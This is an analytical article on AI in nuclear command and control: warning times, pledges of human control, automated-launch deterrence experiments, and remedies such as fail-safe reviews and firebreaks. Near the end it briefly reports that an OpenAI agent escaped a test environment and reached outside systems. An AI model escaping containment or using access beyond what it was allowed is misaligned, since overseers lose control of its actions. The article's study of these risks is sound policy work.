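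The Irregular Warfare Center thinks Russia's hypersonic and counterspace weapons are shortening warning time. Speed is only part of the reason, because ordinary intercontinental missiles are hypersonic too. The newer glide vehicles also fly lower, so ground radars detect them later. Weapons that disable satellites could remove the earliest warning.

Leaders can also lose the time AI saves them even if no new weapon is introduced. SIPRI warns that decision-support systems may push officials to react faster. If each side knows that the other can assess an incident in two minutes, a 20-minute silence might look like preparation for an attack, and a leader who wanted time to think would feel pressure to respond.

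The war with Iran gives some idea of how a military uses faster analysis. The US military seems to have used much of the extra speed to hit more targets. Keating reports that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day with the help of Maven, Palantir's AI command-and-control system. One was a school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. The likely cause was outdated data, though Maven's exact role is still in question. Palantir has since changed Maven to review its underlying intelligence again before recommending a strike, so some of the time saved now goes to checking.

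Whether a leader gets to use the minutes saved by faster analysis depends mainly on whether the country can safely wait. Britain can, because its submarines at sea would survive an attack, and for a country in that position faster analysis is almost entirely beneficial. France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability, according to SIPRI, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which builds in a delay. Russia and the United States keep weapons ready to launch within minutes, and whether their leaders get the extra time depends largely on procedure. A rule could reserve it for another check of the sensors, but without one, officials may move the whole process earlier.

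AI used outside the nuclear forces could make waiting to launch feel less safe, because it may help conventional forces find mobile missiles, submarines and command posts. A government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons has a reason to fire them early. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, but sees more danger for smaller ones such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. Missile flight times between India and Pakistan are also very short because the two countries are neighbours.

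Another danger is that conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, such as the US early-warning satellites that watch for both kinds of attack. If an enemy used AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on one of these satellites during a conventional war, the United States might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were the target.

A deadline might also change the advice. In Payne's games, a deadline was a last turn after which a loss was final, not a limit on thinking time. A leader who tells a model that the missiles must be launched within eight minutes or not at all is describing a similar last chance. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have judged it a cautious adviser.

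### Whether militaries are adopting AI for nuclear decisions

These risks would be smaller if militaries kept AI away from nuclear decisions, and there is a reasonable case that they are holding back. Scharre and Depp support this case with their finding that nuclear operations are a lower priority than other uses of AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war "anytime soon".

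The US military is already adopting language models outside nuclear command. Axios reports that it used Claude during the January 2026 raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Elon Musk's xAI has agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems. Secrecy and high stakes have not kept such models out of military work, though neither example shows nuclear planners consulting one.

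The sceptics may therefore be right about nuclear command and still underestimate the risk. A president learns about a crisis largely from ordinary intelligence reports, and AI already helps write some of them. A ban on AI in nuclear command would not have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship, which brought two nuclear-armed states close to a clash.

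## Government promises of human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have mostly responded to worries about AI in nuclear command by promising that people will stay in control. By July 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made or endorsed a version of this promise, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Some versions cover only the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the work that informs it.

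### What the promises cover

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Two months later, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action "in all cases". Informing the decision would presumably include judging whether a warning is real, while executing it means sending the order and launching the weapons.

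In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower than the 2022 paper because it covers only the decision, not the steps before and after it, but it included China, which had not joined that paper.

American wording has varied since then. In its defence law for fiscal year 2025, Congress wrote that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of" the president's decisions, but did not mention informing them. The Trump administration restored that part in May 2026, promising a human in the loop "for informing and executing" those decisions. It dropped the phrase "all actions critical to", perhaps only as a drafting choice, so the promise no longer explicitly covers every critical action.

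Neither Russia nor India had a clear official position when Su and colleagues reviewed the subject in October 2025. In February 2026, India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Russia said in its report to the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces.

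China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and keep control of the relevant weapons. In 2022, Britain promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI. That phrase specifies who holds authority but not where a prime minister's information comes from. Pakistan supports the principle of human control and in 2024 endorsed broad wording on it at a summit on military AI in South Korea. The Arms Control Association lists no promise by Israel or North Korea.

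However, according to the United Nations record, the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted in committee in late 2025 against a draft resolution that demanded "human control and oversight" of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. The committee passed it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the full General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

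The votes against show that a state can promise human control in its own words and still oppose an international demand for it. They do not prove that those governments have abandoned their promises. The governments may have objected to other parts of the text, such as its statement that nuclear disarmament is the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use, and the United States repeated its promise the following May.

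### An AI warning followed by a human order

The table applies each promise to two versions of a hypothetical case. In both, an AI system combines satellite and radar readings and wrongly rates an attack as 99% certain. The president believes the rating and orders a launch, and crews turn their keys. In the first version, an officer approves the rating without checking it, while in the second it goes straight to the president. For another country's promise, that country's leader takes the president's place.

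| Promise | What needs a person | Officer approves the rating | Rating goes straight to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review and joint paper, 2022 | Critical actions that inform or carry out the decision | Kept | Probably broken |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Political control of the weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Kept | Kept |
| US defence law, fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | Kept | Kept |
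| China, 2025 | Ultimate responsibility and control of weapons | Kept | Kept |
| India, 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Russia, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement | Probably kept | Probably kept |

The broad wording is better because it would probably rule out the second version. This isn't certain because, as Su and colleagues point out, governments have not said which actions are critical, but judging whether an attack is real seems almost certain to count.

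But even the broad promise allows the first version, in which the officer contributes only a signature. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" requires a person to select specific targets and authorise an attack on them. That suits the firing of a weapon but sets no standard for how carefully an officer must check a sensor reading.

Automation bias and a shortage of time both make such careless approval more likely. According to the 2022 review, a president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objects in *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* that the president could have only ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control is meaningful if leaders depend on AI assessments, or need AI just to keep up.

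The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) sets a stricter test. Decision-makers should know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Showing a president "99%" without disclosing that software produced the figure would fail this test, even though it would break none of the promises in the table.

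Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, would judge the whole system by its chance of causing an accidental launch. They start with an AI that invents threat data, then ask how likely each later safeguard is to fail:

yearly risk = false threats per year × chance that backups miss the error × chance that officers miss it × chance that the leader orders a launch

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI produces one false threat per decade, backup systems miss 1 in 100 of them, officers miss 1 in 10 of those, and the leader then orders a launch 1 time in 100. The yearly risk of a launch based on a false threat is 1 in a million. If officers come to trust the software and miss half the errors that reach them, the risk rises to 1 in 200,000, even though the same people still review the warnings and decide whether to launch.

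Saltini and Pan suggest that states could agree on a limit such as 1 in 10 million per year. They borrow the idea from American reactor regulators, who in 1986 set a goal of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The necessary numbers are hard to find. Saltini and Pan concede that the method is poorly suited to human and organisational failures, which are central here. Safeguards, like sensors, can also fail together, so analysts cannot measure each one separately and multiply the results. The calculation may be more useful for finding a weak safeguard than for certifying that a system is safe.

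### Why a state might still automate a launch

A government that fears an attack could kill its leaders has a reason to prefer automatic retaliation to human control, which is why the Soviet Union built Dead Hand. American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a US equivalent in 2019.

During the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, India fired cruise missiles at an airbase near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. They see this extreme time pressure as a significant incentive for Pakistan to use more AI in its nuclear response. Using more AI would not necessarily lead to automatic launch, but a person could check very little in 45 seconds.

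A state might also automate to frighten an opponent. It is hard to threaten a nuclear-armed country convincingly, because carrying out the threat would invite devastating retaliation. Fear of retaliation would not stop a machine programmed to launch. Switching it on is like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

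Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, registered their hypotheses in advance and tested this idea in three survey experiments. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected NATO's action. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

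| Participants | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect on willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 British adults, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, up from 10.9% |
| About 1,060 British adults, February 2024 | Higher | No significant effect |
| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | No significant effect (about 39% in both versions) | Support for defying it about 9 points lower |

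Participants in the first study were told outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second study removed that line, which made it a harder test. Members of the public were randomly assigned one of the two versions, while each MP read both in random order because the sample of MPs was small. In the first study, automation also raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, but it had no significant effect on the MPs' estimates.

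Automation made some of the MPs less willing to risk a launch, even though it did not make them think one was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters.

An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), also gave MPs a vague Russian warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Replacing this with an explicit nuclear threat moved their answers 0.39 points towards backing down on a seven-point scale, and automating the threat moved them another 0.18. A leader could therefore get most of the effect by making the threat explicit, without automating it.

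These surveys measure how people react to a hypothetical threat. A prime minister in a real crisis would have advisers, allies and secret intelligence, and would bear the consequences of a wrong choice. The surveys also don't show whether Putin, or anyone else, would risk a malfunction to seem more determined. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and think most leaders are unlikely to automate the use of nuclear weapons.

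The experiments also left out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing the other side that the machine is switched on. Opponents would know that a government could be bluffing, and a public promise of human control makes its claim even harder to believe. These promises therefore have some practical value even when they are vague.

### Proposed remedies and the objections to them

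An assembly of more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders, adopted the Rome Declaration on 16 July 2026. According to the European Leadership Network, it calls for meaningful human control, longer decision times, better crisis communications, reviews of nuclear safeguards and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. The declaration does not bind any government, and a treaty would need a much more exact term than "reckless".

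Governments could specify what a person must do for each function of the nuclear command system. For early warning, they might require an officer to look at the raw sensor data before passing on an AI rating. This would close the gap in the 2022 wording, but a detailed list could also show an enemy how the system works. Russia objects to terms such as "meaningful human control" in agreements on military AI because international law does not define them, which is a fair criticism but also a reason to define them.

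Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object instead that promising human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues report that this concern led the United States to leave the principle out of a 2023 declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to support.

Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic checks of a country's safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The US Congress ordered one in its defence law for fiscal 2022, covering the country's nuclear weapons, its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and its attack-warning systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed states to carry out new reviews that take account of AI, because older ones could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

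A review is probably the most practical remedy, since a government can begin one without a rival's agreement. It could also test how officers respond to the false 99% rating by feeding corrupted data into a copy of the system. But the review would be secret, so other countries would have to take the results on trust. The findings could also go out of date whenever engineers updated the software.

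Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding agreement against automated launch that each country would also write into its own law. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to deny funding for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. It would also cover vehicles that can carry either conventional or nuclear arms, so that a state could not evade the ban by relabelling these vehicles.

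Verification is the main problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could show them one piece of software and run another after they left. Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to share their source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even with a complete machine-learning model, inspectors might not be able to predict how it would behave in an unfamiliar crisis. Intercepted messages or a human source might expose a violation, but nobody could rely on that. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that checking compliance may be impossible but still favour an agreement, because a government would face greater consequences for breaking a formal public commitment.

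A launch ban would not address the false warning in the example, because a person gave the order. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Daryl Kimball writes that the human-in-the-loop principle is necessary but insufficient. He also wants technical "firebreaks" to block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. The European Leadership Network supports barriers that keep AI tools away from data and functions they are not authorised to use. It cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. That incident is a good reason not to rely on assurances about how a model will behave, though it does not show that a language model could break into nuclear command. Firebreaks would not stop an authorised tool from giving a leader bad advice.

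**Talks between nuclear-armed states.** In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice. A month earlier, UN members had held their first UN-hosted meeting on military AI in general (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The European Leadership Network suggests starting with voluntary exchanges on each country's principles, notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and hotline procedures for incidents involving AI.

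None of this requires inspecting software. A hotline call could also help in the example by letting the accused country deny that it had launched anything, although a real attacker would deny it too. The five-power group that the European Leadership Network favours for such talks leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Governments that see AI as a military advantage may also prefer to reveal very little.

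Kimball and the European Leadership Network both want states to rely less on launching quickly. If missiles took hours to prepare, a leader would have time to learn that a warning was false, whatever software had produced it. Some ways of slowing a launch, such as removing warheads from missiles, would also be easier to inspect than software. The 2022 US review rejects further moves of this kind for land-based missiles, arguing that they could give an enemy more reason to attack in a crisis. That danger is much smaller for submarines at sea.
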